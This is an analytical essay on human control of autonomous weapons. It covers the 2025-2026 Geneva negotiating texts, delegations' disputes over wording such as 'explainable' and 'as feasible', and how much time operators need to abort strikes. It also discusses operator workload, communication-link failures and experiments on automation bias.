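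The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy has a similar scope and words its measures with "should". The United States launched it in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. Under the declaration, states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its capabilities and limits and to resist automation bias. They should also have safeguards against failures, such as the ability to deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour.

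The condition about unintended behaviour may not cover the truck case, in which the software identifies an army truck and attacks it as its designers intended. Nothing has malfunctioned, but the strike may be unlawful because of the passengers. If the deactivation system is built only to catch malfunctions, the operator might have no way to stop the strike.

### The Geneva text of December 2025

The Geneva talks took place in the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS), which decides by consensus, so a single state can block any wording. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised a "rolling text" as delegations argued. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, applies only to autonomous weapons, so it does not cover decision-support software or weapons that need human permission for each strike.

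Its clauses come in several strengths:

- **"It is prohibited"** to use a weapon that is inherently indiscriminate, or one whose effects in an attack nobody can anticipate and limit as IHL requires.
- Context-appropriate human judgement and control **"is needed"** to ensure that use complies with international law.
- States **"should"** ensure that control through measures such as limits on targets, duration, area and number of engagements, and a bar on the weapon significantly changing its own mission parameters.
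- States **"should"** test the weapons, train operators, and prevent or mitigate automation bias "as much as possible".
- States **"should"** provide "understandable human-machine interfaces".
- States **"must"** ensure individual accountability, suppress violations, and have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents.

If the strike on the truck went ahead, the state would have to be able to investigate it, but the text only recommends that the state give the operator an interface that might have prevented the strike.

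Under the clause on stopping the weapon, states should ensure that someone can deactivate it in a timely manner "and/or" that it has a self-destruct, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation mechanism. The "or" weakens the clause, because a munition with a timer and no radio link would comply, even though a timer might not have saved the passengers on the bus. The text also leaves "timely" undefined.

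The December text covers only two of the five conditions for saving the family, which are understanding and, as an option, a means of stopping the attack. It has no clause giving the operator current information about the target, a minimum time to judge that information, or the authority to refuse a strike.

| | US directive (2023) | NATO principles (2021) | Political Declaration (2023) | Geneva rolling text (December 2025) |
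|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the system | **Will:** interfaces that trained operators readily understand | **Will:** AI that is appropriately understandable and transparent | **Should:** training in the system's capabilities and limits | **Should:** understandable interfaces, testing and training |
| Stopping it | **Will:** clear procedures for deactivation | **Will:** steps such as deactivation if behaviour is unintended | **Should:** safeguards such as deactivation if behaviour is unintended | **Should:** timely deactivation "and/or" self-destruction or similar |
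| Covers software that only recommends? | Not if it is separate from a weapon | Yes | Yes | No |
| Status | Order within the US military | Political commitment | Political commitment | Draft |

The strictest wording about interfaces appears in the internal policy of a state that opposed turning such rules into a treaty. These positions are compatible, because a government may think a rule is good engineering and still not want foreign courts and rivals to hold it to that rule.

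### What happened to "explainable"

States named explainability as an element of human control in 2020, and an earlier rolling text asked for effects that are predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The December version left that phrase out. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots still welcomed the paragraph in that version that contains the interface clause. Speaking the same day about the paragraphs on testing and training, Stop Killer Robots (2026) asked states to delete the words "in addition to their legal obligations", because it wanted the advice in those paragraphs to become the basis for legal rules.

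The four adjectives reappeared in paragraph 39(c) of the draft report that the chair circulated in July 2026. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC called for states to keep them. It argued that this paragraph, together with the prohibition on weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit, puts into practice the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks. The argument is convincing for "predictable", since an attacker who can't predict what a weapon will hit can't judge whether the attack is lawful. It's less convincing for "explainable", since gunners can fire lawfully without an explanation for where each shell lands.

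When delegates discussed the clause on 2 September, they disagreed about what its words meant and how high a standard they set. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a set of automatic and unofficial transcripts, Britain said that "traceable" generally refers to engineers' ability to reconstruct the data and decision logic behind an AI system's output, not to tracing a weapon back to the person accountable for it. In this sense, traceability is closely related to explainability. Britain suggested that the text refer simply to explainability, and that a system's outputs be explainable to the people who make decisions about developing and using it.

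Australia was more concerned with the standard required. Its delegate said the terms have separate technical meanings, and that what matters is whether a system is predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and keep its effects within IHL. Australia therefore wanted a qualifier such as "adequately". Singapore noted that the United Arab Emirates and others kept asking what standard of predictability and reliability the text required, and it supported "adequately" or "sufficiently", as did Japan. A qualifier is reasonable, since no weapon is perfectly predictable, but neither word specifies how much is enough, and nobody proposed a figure or a test.

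A delegate from Utrecht University, speaking also for the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security, proposed avoiding the argument over the adjectives by adding a sentence that advised states to keep records such as operational logs. The delegate said that other paragraphs already covered most of what the adjectives meant, with traceability the least covered. Engineers can build logging into a system and inspectors can check the logs, so the proposed wording is more concrete than the adjectives.

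On the morning of 3 September, the chair presented a revised draft. According to the United Nations transcript, he acknowledged that some delegations did not see the terms as agreed IHL language with a shared meaning, and said he had clarified what they required in this context. He also changed the opening of the paragraph, under which states were to ensure that people understand the weapon's capabilities and limits. He thought understanding was difficult to ensure, so under the new wording states would ensure that the capabilities and limits can be understood. That standard is much easier to meet, because a state could meet it even if the weapon's operators did not understand them.

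The revised clause kept "predictable", "reliable" and "traceable" but dropped "explainable". Britain had suggested keeping "explainable" and dropping "traceable" instead. According to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon, Chile, Pakistan, Austria and Peru regretted the removal, and Stop Killer Robots said it could see no reason for it. None of these states refused to join a consensus because of the removal. Peru said only that it would want the word back if others reopened the clause.

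The United States preferred to delete what remained of 39(c), though it was willing to work on the concepts if the paragraph stated more clearly that their purpose was compliance with IHL. Israel supported deletion and objected especially to "traceable", saying it was unclear what standard the word set or how it related to IHL. Türkiye accepted "adequately reliable" but pointed out that "predictable" now had no qualifier. It said that nobody can guarantee absolute predictability for a learning system or any complex system, including a human operator. Pakistan replied that it wasn't asking for absolute predictability, but that people can't anticipate a weapon's effects if its behaviour is unpredictable. It also said it couldn't see how to ensure accountability without traceability.

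That afternoon, the University of Nottingham proposed definitions that help show what the deletion would change. Traceability would mean recording, keeping and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour, and explainability would mean understanding them in foreseeable conditions of use. A weapon could therefore be traceable without being explainable. Like the "musts" in the December text, traceability mostly helps people investigating after an attack. After the strike on the truck, investigators could replay the data and see which features led the software to mark it, even if the operator had no idea at the time.

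Even so, losing "explainable" would probably do less harm than the campaigners feared, provided the clause on interfaces survived. An operator could learn from an explanation that the software recognised the shape of the truck and can't detect passengers, but good training could also teach this. The explanation still wouldn't show the operator the family. Experiments would have to settle whether explanations improve operators' decisions. The more serious threat was Russia's proposal on 3 September, supported by India, to change "should" to "are encouraged to" in the paragraph that seems to have developed from the interface clause. Switzerland and Ireland objected that the wording was already weak, and the chair left the matter open.

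### Human control as a legal standard

A bigger dispute concerned the paragraph on human judgement and control. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, Bonnie Docherty said the July draft of that paragraph included a responsible chain of command, operational limits, assurances that only a human can change the weapon's targets and mission, and the ability to deactivate or neutralise it. She asked states to keep all of these and to add "human" to both "judgment" and "control".

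The chair had proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". According to the United Nations transcript, Israel supported the change because it thought the original phrase could lead people to think that humans must keep control throughout the weapon's operation. In its view, people can exercise judgement through design, operating limits, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon, without supervising every stage. Britain also supported the change, arguing that some controls are technical or organisational, but that the judgement that applies the law must remain human.

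The United States has long objected to treating human control as a legal standard, because it doesn't think IHL contains such a standard. In the September talks, American delegates therefore accepted "must" where a sentence reflected an existing legal obligation, and otherwise wanted something weaker. They proposed "need to" for the duty to have internal mechanisms for dealing with incidents. Britain and South Korea agreed, Panama wanted to keep "must", and Russia preferred "are encouraged to". The revised draft had already cut the words about investigation and reporting from that sentence, and the British delegate observed that the sentence no longer had an object.

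Under the American rule, "must" is only for duties that every state already accepts, so a disputed duty such as live review can never get more than a "should", however good the case for it. The rule protects states from accidentally accepting new obligations, but it also prevents the text from settling the dispute that made people want a text.

One proposed wording would require that people keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this seemed to require constant human control, which it said contradicts the idea of autonomy. It added that such control would be impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and a person could not intervene meaningfully.

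Singapore's objection holds for air defence but not for slower weapons. An operator can remain able to stop a weapon without constantly controlling it. For a munition that circles for hours, whether the operator keeps that ability depends on cost, radio links and jamming. A clause could have exempted defences against incoming missiles and kept the rule for all other weapons.

The ICRC supports strict rules, but it agreed that IHL doesn't necessarily require direct human control over the weapon. It said the law requires people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack. It also noted that the clauses on limits and deactivation already used the word "can", so a user would have to be able to stop the weapon but would not have to stop it in every case. However, it insisted that all the listed measures are necessary for every autonomous weapon, even if the details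 vary.

Canada disagreed with that last point. It said that people might exercise control directly or indirectly, before or during an attack, and that the listed measures are not existing obligations and do not all have to be applied together. On this reading, a commander could choose a small area and a short mission and leave out the abort command, which would be sensible for an artillery shell. For the munition hunting buses, a government could use the same reading to justify a six-hour mission with no radio link, as long as it could point to some other measure on the list. Bangladesh had complained that phrases such as "inter alia" could turn essential safeguards into options.

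### "As feasible"

The revised draft of 3 September also added the words "as feasible" to paragraph 36, on the factors people should consider when exercising judgement. Sri Lanka asked the chair to reconsider. Its delegate argued that the phrase would turn a legal duty into an operational preference, and that in very intense fighting a state could leave an algorithm's attacks unmonitored and justify this by saying that monitoring wasn't feasible.

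The word "feasible" is common in this area of law and doesn't usually excuse attackers from their duties. Under Article 57, attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, and if they remain seriously unsure, they must still hold back. A commander who can't feasibly watch a weapon can still consider that fact and decide not to launch it. But if commanders must consider the circumstances only "as feasible", the text doesn't clearly require them to consider even that fact.

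Sri Lanka's worry about intense operations is also justified because armies partly choose their own pace. Commanders who launch two hundred autonomous munitions in an hour can truthfully report that their three operators couldn't monitor them all. The phrase is safe only if people judge feasibility before the launch, when they can still choose to send fewer munitions.

The word "feasible" also appeared briefly in the paragraphs on bias. The revised draft said that states should prevent and mitigate unintended bias and automation bias "as feasible", where earlier texts had "as much as possible". Britain, Switzerland and Belgium preferred the older wording. Norway pointed out that "should" only encourages states to act and doesn't require the impossible. The United States suggested having no qualifier, Britain agreed, and the chair removed it. The sentence kept "should", although Ukraine had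 asked for "must" the day before, arguing that mitigating bias is part of the duty to take precautions.

### The report of 4 September

On the last afternoon, the chair put on record how delegations understood the scope of the text. According to the United Nations transcript, whether the text covers a system depends on what the system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The text also distinguishes between a specific group of targets that people have chosen, such as a particular enemy formation, and a category of targets from which the weapon selects. Weapons that select from a category are still covered, so the munition that searches for any bus of a certain shape is an autonomous weapon under this definition.

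Türkiye then said it would join the consensus on the understanding that every "must" reflects obligations a state already has, and only to the extent that it has them. Türkiye isn't a party to Additional Protocol I, and it did not accept that the "musts" describe customary law that binds all states. It also understood that the terms "control" and "human judgment" create no standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct human control over a weapon at every phase of its use.

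If other states read the text the same way, it adds no obligations. The "must" provisions repeat duties each state already has, and the "should" provisions are advice, so a government that ignored the advice on deactivation would not be breaking any rule for that reason alone. The advice may still be useful, because officers write it into manuals, engineers write it into specifications, and courts sometimes look at such texts to decide what a careful state would have done.

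The group finished the text in a closed session that evening and adopted it by consensus. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed and that the text was not yet public. The UN disarmament office, UNODA, has since listed the final report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The transcripts of the open sessions end before the adoption, so they don't show whether the final wording of the disputed clauses keeps "predictable", "traceable" and "as feasible", or whether it restores "explainable".

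The chair described the result four days later, at a meeting to prepare the Convention's review conference. According to another automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said the report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, and includes measures for exercising them. He added that its risk-reduction measures are based on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons can be understood. So at least the weaker wording about understanding appears to have stayed in the report.

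Austria told the same meeting that the outcome was well below its expectations and complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia welcomed the report and said that human control is an important element in complying with IHL, but that each state should decide on its forms and methods. Under that position, Russia can endorse human control and still field a weapon that nobody supervises, as long as it counts an earlier decision as the control.

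### The mandate until 2028

The review conference met in November 2026 and ended on the 21st. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed negotiating a legally binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). A majority supported binding rules, while the United States and Russia opposed them. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported that some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop".

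The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. A binding protocol remains possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement, although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity and pointed to a General Assembly committee resolution in October in which 163 states had called for negotiations. Despite that majority, the Convention's consensus rule allows a handful of states to block a treaty.

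The September text could still become stronger or weaker. A binding protocol could turn its advice on interfaces and deactivation into obligations, and could remove the "or" that allows a timer in place of an abort command. The group could instead adopt Russia's wording, "are encouraged to", and leave each government to decide what its operators see. For now, operators depend on existing international humanitarian law and on the policy of the army that built their interface.

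## How much time an operator has and needs

The Geneva drafts asked for "timely" deactivation but didn't define "timely". One possible definition is that the operator's review time must fit inside the intervention window. The review time is how long the operator needs to act on the decisive information. The intervention window runs from when that information reaches the operator to the last moment when anyone can still stop the attack.

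In the truck case, the review time has five parts:

1. Noticing that something on the screen has changed, which takes longer if the operator is looking at another weapon.
2. Understanding the change: the moving shapes are people, they are climbing in, and they seem to be civilians.
3. Judging whether the strike would still be proportionate.
4. Giving the command, through whatever menus and confirmations the software requires.
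5. Waiting for the command to reach the weapon and take effect.

Designers can shorten the fourth part. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) discusses a driver watching her car park itself near a tree. She can take over and park it herself, or just press a button that makes it change direction. Similarly, an operator can press "break off" much faster than they can plot a new flight path.

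The incoming video is also delayed. If it is three seconds old when it appears on the screen, the munition is three seconds closer to the truck than it looks, and the operator has three seconds less to stop the attack.

Review times vary from case to case, so the time condition has to state how often the operator must have enough time, such as in 95% of cases. An average isn't enough, because the seconds an operator saves reviewing one truck don't help a family in the next truck if that review takes too long.

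### A window of fifteen seconds

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator can abort a munition until 15 seconds after the decisive image arrives. In trials, the median review takes 12 seconds, and one in twenty takes longer than 20 seconds. A demonstration would probably go well, because the median review leaves three seconds to spare. But if the standard is that 95% of reviews must finish in time, operators need at least 20 seconds, and this system gives them five seconds too few.

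The number of late aborts depends on how review times are distributed. If they follow a lognormal distribution, in which most reviews take a similar amount of time and a few take much longer, about 76% would finish within 15 seconds. Nearly one abort in four would therefore come too late, even though the average review would take only 12.6 seconds. For 99% of reviews to finish in time, the window would have to be about 25 seconds.

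One way the army could fix this is to alert the operator earlier. If the software did so when people started walking towards the truck, five seconds before anyone climbed in, the operator could already be looking at the right part of the screen. In the best case, this would add five seconds to the window and just meet the standard. It would probably help less, because people walking near a truck may walk past it, and the operator can't finish judging the strike until they get in.

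The army could also make it possible to abort later. If the munition could still steer into an empty field ten seconds later than it can now, the window would be 25 seconds, and about 99% of reviews would finish in time.

The munition could instead keep circling until the operator approved the attack. A slow review would then delay the strike rather than let it go ahead, so the operator would have no deadline for catching a problem that was already visible, such as a family sitting in the truck. But the family might climb in just after the operator approves, and then the 15-second window would apply again. A weapon that requires approval may therefore still need an abort command.

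Pausing also has a drawback. *Human-controllable AI*, a 2025 paper on human control of automated systems, describes a trade-off for self-driving vehicles and industrial robots, where people may have only seconds or milliseconds to intervene. According to the paper, if designers give the machine too much freedom, people respond too late, but if they give it too little, people have to take over so often that they tire.

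In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) score cyber weapons partly on a similar interval, the time between an action becoming observable and becoming irreversible. They rate it from 0 if these happen together to 1 if they are hours apart. They give this rating a tenth of the total weight and divide the rest among ratings for understanding, prediction, override and audit, but say the weights are only illustrative.

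Because the ratings are added together, a weapon that gives its operator no time but has perfect marks for everything else would score 0.90. This is above the pass mark of 0.875 that Nayak and colleagues calculate for a target with an 85% chance of being civilian. They point out the same problem with their override rating, and say that users must also check each rating separately. A separate check is right for time, since perfect records don't help an operator who has no time to use them.

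### One operator, many weapons

So far the operator has had only one truck to watch. Engineers use a quantity called fan-out to estimate how many robots one person can handle. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, give the standard formula:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Neglect time is how long a person can ignore a robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to restore it. If a drone can manage alone for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, one operator can handle six drones, a fan-out of six, because the operator can attend to five others while the first manages alone.

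For a weapon, "acceptable" has to include the risk of an unlawful strike. In the earlier invented example, a requisitioned bus had a 1.4% chance of returning to civilian use within ten minutes. An army that tolerated that risk could let ten minutes pass between checks. To halve the risk, it would have to check about every five minutes, and if each check took two minutes, the fan-out would fall from six to 3.5. So the number of weapons an operator can supervise depends partly on how much danger to civilians the army accepts.

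The formula also assumes that the operator responds at once. Cummings and Mitchell add to the interaction time the time a drone waits while the operator deals with another drone, and the time it waits because the operator hasn't noticed the problem. If these waits add three minutes to a two-minute interaction, the fan-out falls from six to three.

In one experiment, 12 people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones flew themselves, but people had to change plans when something unexpected happened. In the most automated version, the software armed and fired the weapons unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds.

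Waits caused by unnoticed problems averaged 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for dealing with a problem and 35 seconds for queueing. The standard deviation of the unnoticed time was 240 seconds, so some people did far worse than average. Including the waits reduced the estimated number of drones a person could handle by 36% in the version with the veto, where people had the least to do, and by up to 67% in the other versions.

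Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are unreliable. Many of the problems involved scheduling, such as a drone left circling because someone forgot to fire, and an operator might notice a family faster or slower than a problem of that kind. But the result suggests that an army could spend a lot on faster buttons and radio links without shortening the longest delay.

One version of the software was meant to reduce the workload by highlighting upcoming busy periods and recommending ways to avoid them. People using it became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and failed to notice drones that needed attention.

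### A queue of recommendations

Decision-support software creates a similar problem, because recommendations can arrive faster than people can review them. Suppose it produces 30 recommendations an hour and a proper review takes five minutes. Reviewing them all takes 150 minutes of work every hour, the full time of 2.5 people. With two reviewers, the backlog grows by six recommendations an hour unless they review less thoroughly. Three reviewers can keep up, but they are busy 83% of the time.

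Utilisation is the percentage of time that a person is busy. According to Cummings and Mitchell, several studies have found that performance gets much worse when utilisation is above about 70%. To stay below that level, this team needs a fourth reviewer, which brings utilisation down to 63%.

Adding a fourth reviewer to a team of three also shortens the queue. In a standard queueing model, where recommendations arrive at random and review times vary widely around the average, it cuts the average wait before a reviewer opens a recommendation from about seven minutes to about one. One in twenty recommendations waits more than 26 minutes with three reviewers, and more than six minutes with four. If a recommendation is based on a rocket launcher being parked beside a house, it could easily be wrong after half an hour in the queue.

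The other way to keep up is to shorten the reviews. If the software doubles its output to 60 recommendations an hour, three reviewers have at most three minutes for each, or just over two minutes if they are to stay below 70% utilisation. At 20 seconds each, the speed of some approvals that *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites, one person could review 180 an hour. A commander who sets the pace of recommendations and the number of reviewers therefore also sets the review time, perhaps without realising it.

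### Sixteen missiles

In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan describe an experiment by Cummings and Guerlain. In it, 42 US Navy personnel each supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated Tactical Tomahawks, cruise missiles that operators can redirect in flight. The missiles flew themselves. New targets appeared every two or four minutes, depending on the condition, and the participants chose which missiles to redirect to them.

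Cummings and Guerlain found that people with 16 missiles performed significantly worse than people with 8 or 12, at both speeds. They also concluded that 70% utilisation was a valid warning level. Cummings and colleagues note a similar decline among air traffic controllers who monitor more than 16 aircraft.

This doesn't show that one person can lawfully supervise 12 missiles. The participants had to find the best missile for a target somebody else had chosen, with the relevant facts on two screens. They didn't have to work out whether a truck contained a family. That kind of judgement could take much longer, so the safe number might be much lower than 12.

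The participants also had to answer questions in a chat window, as navy personnel did during the 2003 Iraq war. Researchers told them repeatedly that chat was the least important task, but Cummings's *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces* reports that many still answered every message before dealing with an urgent retargeting problem. People who were still answering a message ten seconds after a retargeting alert tended to have lower overall scores. The correlation was modest, and Cummings calls the analysis exploratory, but the result shows why review times measured with a single task on the screen may be too optimistic.

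Other estimates depend on what the operator has to do. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) reviews estimates that one person can control five combat drones attacking air defences, or eight munitions searching a wide area. The second estimate assumes that the munitions can find targets and divide up the work without help, which they couldn't yet do. The review also describes studies in which people controlling up to four drones did better when they had to approve the software's plans than when they could only veto them. But every approval is another task, so an army that requires approval must also limit the number of drones each operator controls.

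The most impressive contrary result is in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023), which concludes that one person can supervise such a swarm. At a US Army training site in November 2021, two trained commanders took turns controlling a mixed swarm of ground robots and drones through a virtual-reality headset. Software estimated their workload from physical measurements and a model of what they had to look at, and classified them as overloaded in only 3.2% of 12,181 estimates. They completed their missions. Adams told IEEE Spectrum that earlier theories and results, mostly from ground robots, had suggested that a person's workload would rise with the number of robots and often make performance worse.

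The commanders managed this by giving orders to groups, such as telling several drones to survey a building, while the software chose the vehicles and their routes. They didn't review each robot's decisions. The exercise also left out the hardest part of such a review, which is telling hostile fighters from non-combatants. Printed tags stood in for both, and a robot could identify either by looking up the tag's number. Adams and colleagues show that one person can direct a hundred robots, but they didn't test whether that person could also check a hundred identifications of real people.

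The number of drones may also change suddenly. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished during each clip, and people had to name its colour. Small changes in the number of drones from one clip to the next made little difference to accuracy, but people did worse after a jump of eight or more than when the number stayed the same. Hunt and colleagues also say that how many drones a person can manage depends on the task and the display. An operator who handles eight munitions well might therefore struggle when another eight arrive at once.

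### Seconds for some weapons, hours for others

There are few public figures on how late operators can abort particular weapons, so some of the times below are rough estimates calculated from assumed speeds.

| Situation | Time available | Can a person review it? |
|---|---|---|
| Close-in gun firing at an incoming missile | About 7 seconds, if the missile covers the last 2 km at 300 metres a second (assumed) | Rarely |
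| Patriot air defence in automatic mode | About 15 seconds to veto, according to Cummings and colleagues | Only with simple, reliable information |
| Loitering munition while it circles | Minutes or hours | Yes, if the link works |
| Loitering munition in its final dive | About 14 seconds from 1,000 metres up at 70 metres a second (assumed) | Often too late |
| Planned air strike | Commonly several hours in all, according to Cummings and Mitchell | Yes, before the weapon's release |
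| Swarm of 100 drones | 6 seconds per question, if each drone raises one every ten minutes (assumed) | Not one by one |

Cummings and colleagues judge that the 15 seconds a Patriot operator had wasn't enough to both sort out false targets on the radar and check by other means whether an aircraft was friendly. The system also had a mode in which an operator had to approve each launch, but crews usually left it in automatic.

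An operator may have little time to stop an attack even when the weapon has a long flight. A Tomahawk can hit a target more than 1,000 miles away, which takes nearly two hours at 550 miles an hour. If a drone shows a family boarding the target truck an hour before impact, an operator who can redirect the missile has plenty of time, but if the family boards ten seconds before impact, the operator has only those ten seconds to respond.

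Long missions still help because more of the relevant facts are likely to emerge while the operator can act on them. The munition hunting buses flew for two hours before anything went wrong, and ten minutes remained after the bus filled with civilians. Ten minutes is ample if the link works and someone is watching. The same operator would have only 14 seconds if the first clear picture of the passengers came during the dive.

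### The argument from speed

The main military objection to live review is that an army that waits for a person to approve each shot will lose the engagement. If two sides have similar weapons and one needs 12 seconds for human approval, the other fires first. Singapore made a version of this argument for air defence, where it is hard to answer. A missile that reaches a ship while an officer is still reading the screen can kill the crew, and one that reaches a city can kill the civilians the review was meant to protect.

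Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) extend the objection beyond air defence in *Meaningful Human Command*. They argue that meaningful human control assumes machines with little autonomy and operators who micromanage them, and that it prevents armies from gaining the military advantages of AI. They instead propose "meaningful human command", modelled on mission command. Under mission command, commanders state an operation's purpose, its limits and the risk they will accept, then trust subordinates to decide how to carry it out. Armies adopted mission command partly because a lieutenant who had to ask permission for everything would miss most opportunities.

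But a lieutenant who sees civilians on the bus can realise that the commander wouldn't want the attack to continue, even if the order didn't mention buses. Mission command depends on that kind of shared understanding. A munition can respond to the passengers only if its sensors detect them and its designers have programmed a response. Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "yes and no" when they ask whether machines can meet several of the principles of mission command.

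The usual reply to the argument from speed is that many attacks on land aren't that urgent. In Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control*, Emily Defina, a legal adviser at the ICRC, argues that armies may need to design and use autonomous systems at human speed. The attacker mostly sets the deadline for a planned strike on a depot or a barracks, unlike in missile defence, where the enemy sets it.

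The speed of the weapon matters less here than the consequences of waiting. If a munition circles for another minute while someone checks a parked truck, it will likely just burn some fuel and run a small risk that the truck drives away. If the truck is a rocket launcher about to fire on a town, more people may die because of that minute than the review would save. So the argument from speed does apply to some attacks on land, but its supporters need to show what harm a delay would do in each kind of attack, not just how quickly the software works.

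Fast software can leave more time for review. Suppose analysts used to need 30 minutes to find a target, and software now does it in one. An army that adds a careful five-minute review still finishes in six minutes, a fifth of the old time. It would lose some of its advantage over an enemy that skips the review, which matters more if the target would be gone five minutes later.

Supporters of autonomy also argue that a weapon that needs an operator's permission to attack would be useless if the enemy cut the communications link between them.

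### When the link fails

McFarland says people need information and control, and with a remote weapon both usually depend on radio. Even if the link never fails, it can be too slow to deliver an abort in time. In the earlier example, 76% of aborts arrived within the 15-second window, but only half would if every command took three seconds longer to reach the munition.

Links also fail without enemy interference. In the exercise that Adams and colleagues describe, the robots used a mobile-phone-type network and sometimes lost contact when buildings came between them and the base station. Interruptions are normal underwater. Landreth and Pfau, two US Navy officers, write that water quickly weakens light and electronic signals, so drones far from their submarine would send occasional status updates instead of continuous data. If such a drone carried a weapon, the operator might learn of a change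 only after the attack and so have no chance to intervene, however long the mission lasted.

An unreliable link makes the whole check less reliable. If reviews finish in time in 95% of cases and the link works 90% of the time, only about 86% of aborts succeed, assuming the two are independent. To reach 95% overall with a link that works 96% of the time, reviews would have to finish in time in 99% of cases. These figures are optimistic in war, because the enemy is most likely to jam the link when it expects an attack, which is when the operator needs it. In their scores for cyber weapons, Nayak and colleagues give only half marks for override when an abort command depends on a channel that may be unavailable.

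If a weapon attacks unless its operator vetoes the attack, and the communications link fails, the operator may not know that the veto didn't arrive. Designers could make such a weapon safer by having it break off the attack when it stops receiving a regular signal from the operator. But an enemy with a cheap jammer could then protect every target within range, which gives armies an obvious reason to reject that design.

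It may be acceptable for a weapon hunting warships far from civilian shipping to keep operating without a link to its operator. If the munition hunting buses does so, only the limits the commander set before launch protect the passengers.

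## Experiments on whether people catch the machine's errors

An operator with enough time and a working link can still let an unlawful strike go ahead by trusting the software too much. This tendency, called automation bias, is why Sharkey rejected weapons whose operators only approve attacks. Psychologists have tested for it in laboratories since the 1990s.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on a wrong recommendation, as when an operator approves a strike on a farmer's truck that the software has labelled an army vehicle. An error of omission is failing to act because the software gave no alert, as when a family climbs into a real army truck and the operator, seeing no warning, doesn't notice them. The operator has to test a specific claim to avoid the first error, but has to keep looking for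 things the software hasn't flagged to avoid the second.

People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, of rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. If an operator attacks a truck despite the software's correct warning that there are civilians inside, the error can kill them, just as accepting wrong advice can.

### Approving a wrong recommendation

Most experiments test errors of commission because these tests are easier to set up. The researcher shows someone a case with bad advice and sees whether they follow it.

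Cummings and Guerlain's *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool* describes an experiment from their work on the interface for the Tactical Tomahawk missile. They trained 64 engineering students for about an hour and a half, then gave each two trials. The students used a printed table of missile data to choose the best missile to send to a target that had just appeared. In one version of the table, icons also marked the computer's suggestions.

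Cummings and Guerlain concluded that more automation didn't necessarily improve people's performance and that the suggestions carried a risk of automation bias, so the design kept automation to a minimum for this decision. Two trials on paper can't show how an operator would behave after months with the real system, but the researchers' explanation of the risk is useful. A computer's suggestion leaves out any information the computer lacks, such as an intelligence report that a second target will soon appear, and a person who goes straight to the suggestion may never consider what is missing.

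In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) compared software that recommended which target to engage with software that only organised the information. When the software was usually right, its occasional errors harmed people's decisions more if it recommended targets than if it only organised information. When it was wrong more often, both kinds made people less accurate.

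*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They then saw a recommendation attributed to a teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly made about half of the recommendations wrong.

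Participants changed 23% of their answers. The teammate's advice was random and there were only two possible answers, so it must have contradicted participants about half the time. If participants hardly ever changed an answer that the teammate agreed with, they changed their answers in nearly half of the disagreements.

Many participants had little skill at the task. In the practice rounds, with clear pictures and no time limit, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, and guessing would have averaged 2.5. Someone who is guessing does no worse by following random advice. The 23% also includes people who changed a wrong answer to a right one. The experiment is therefore better evidence about who follows an adviser's advice than about how often a competent operator would approve a bad strike.

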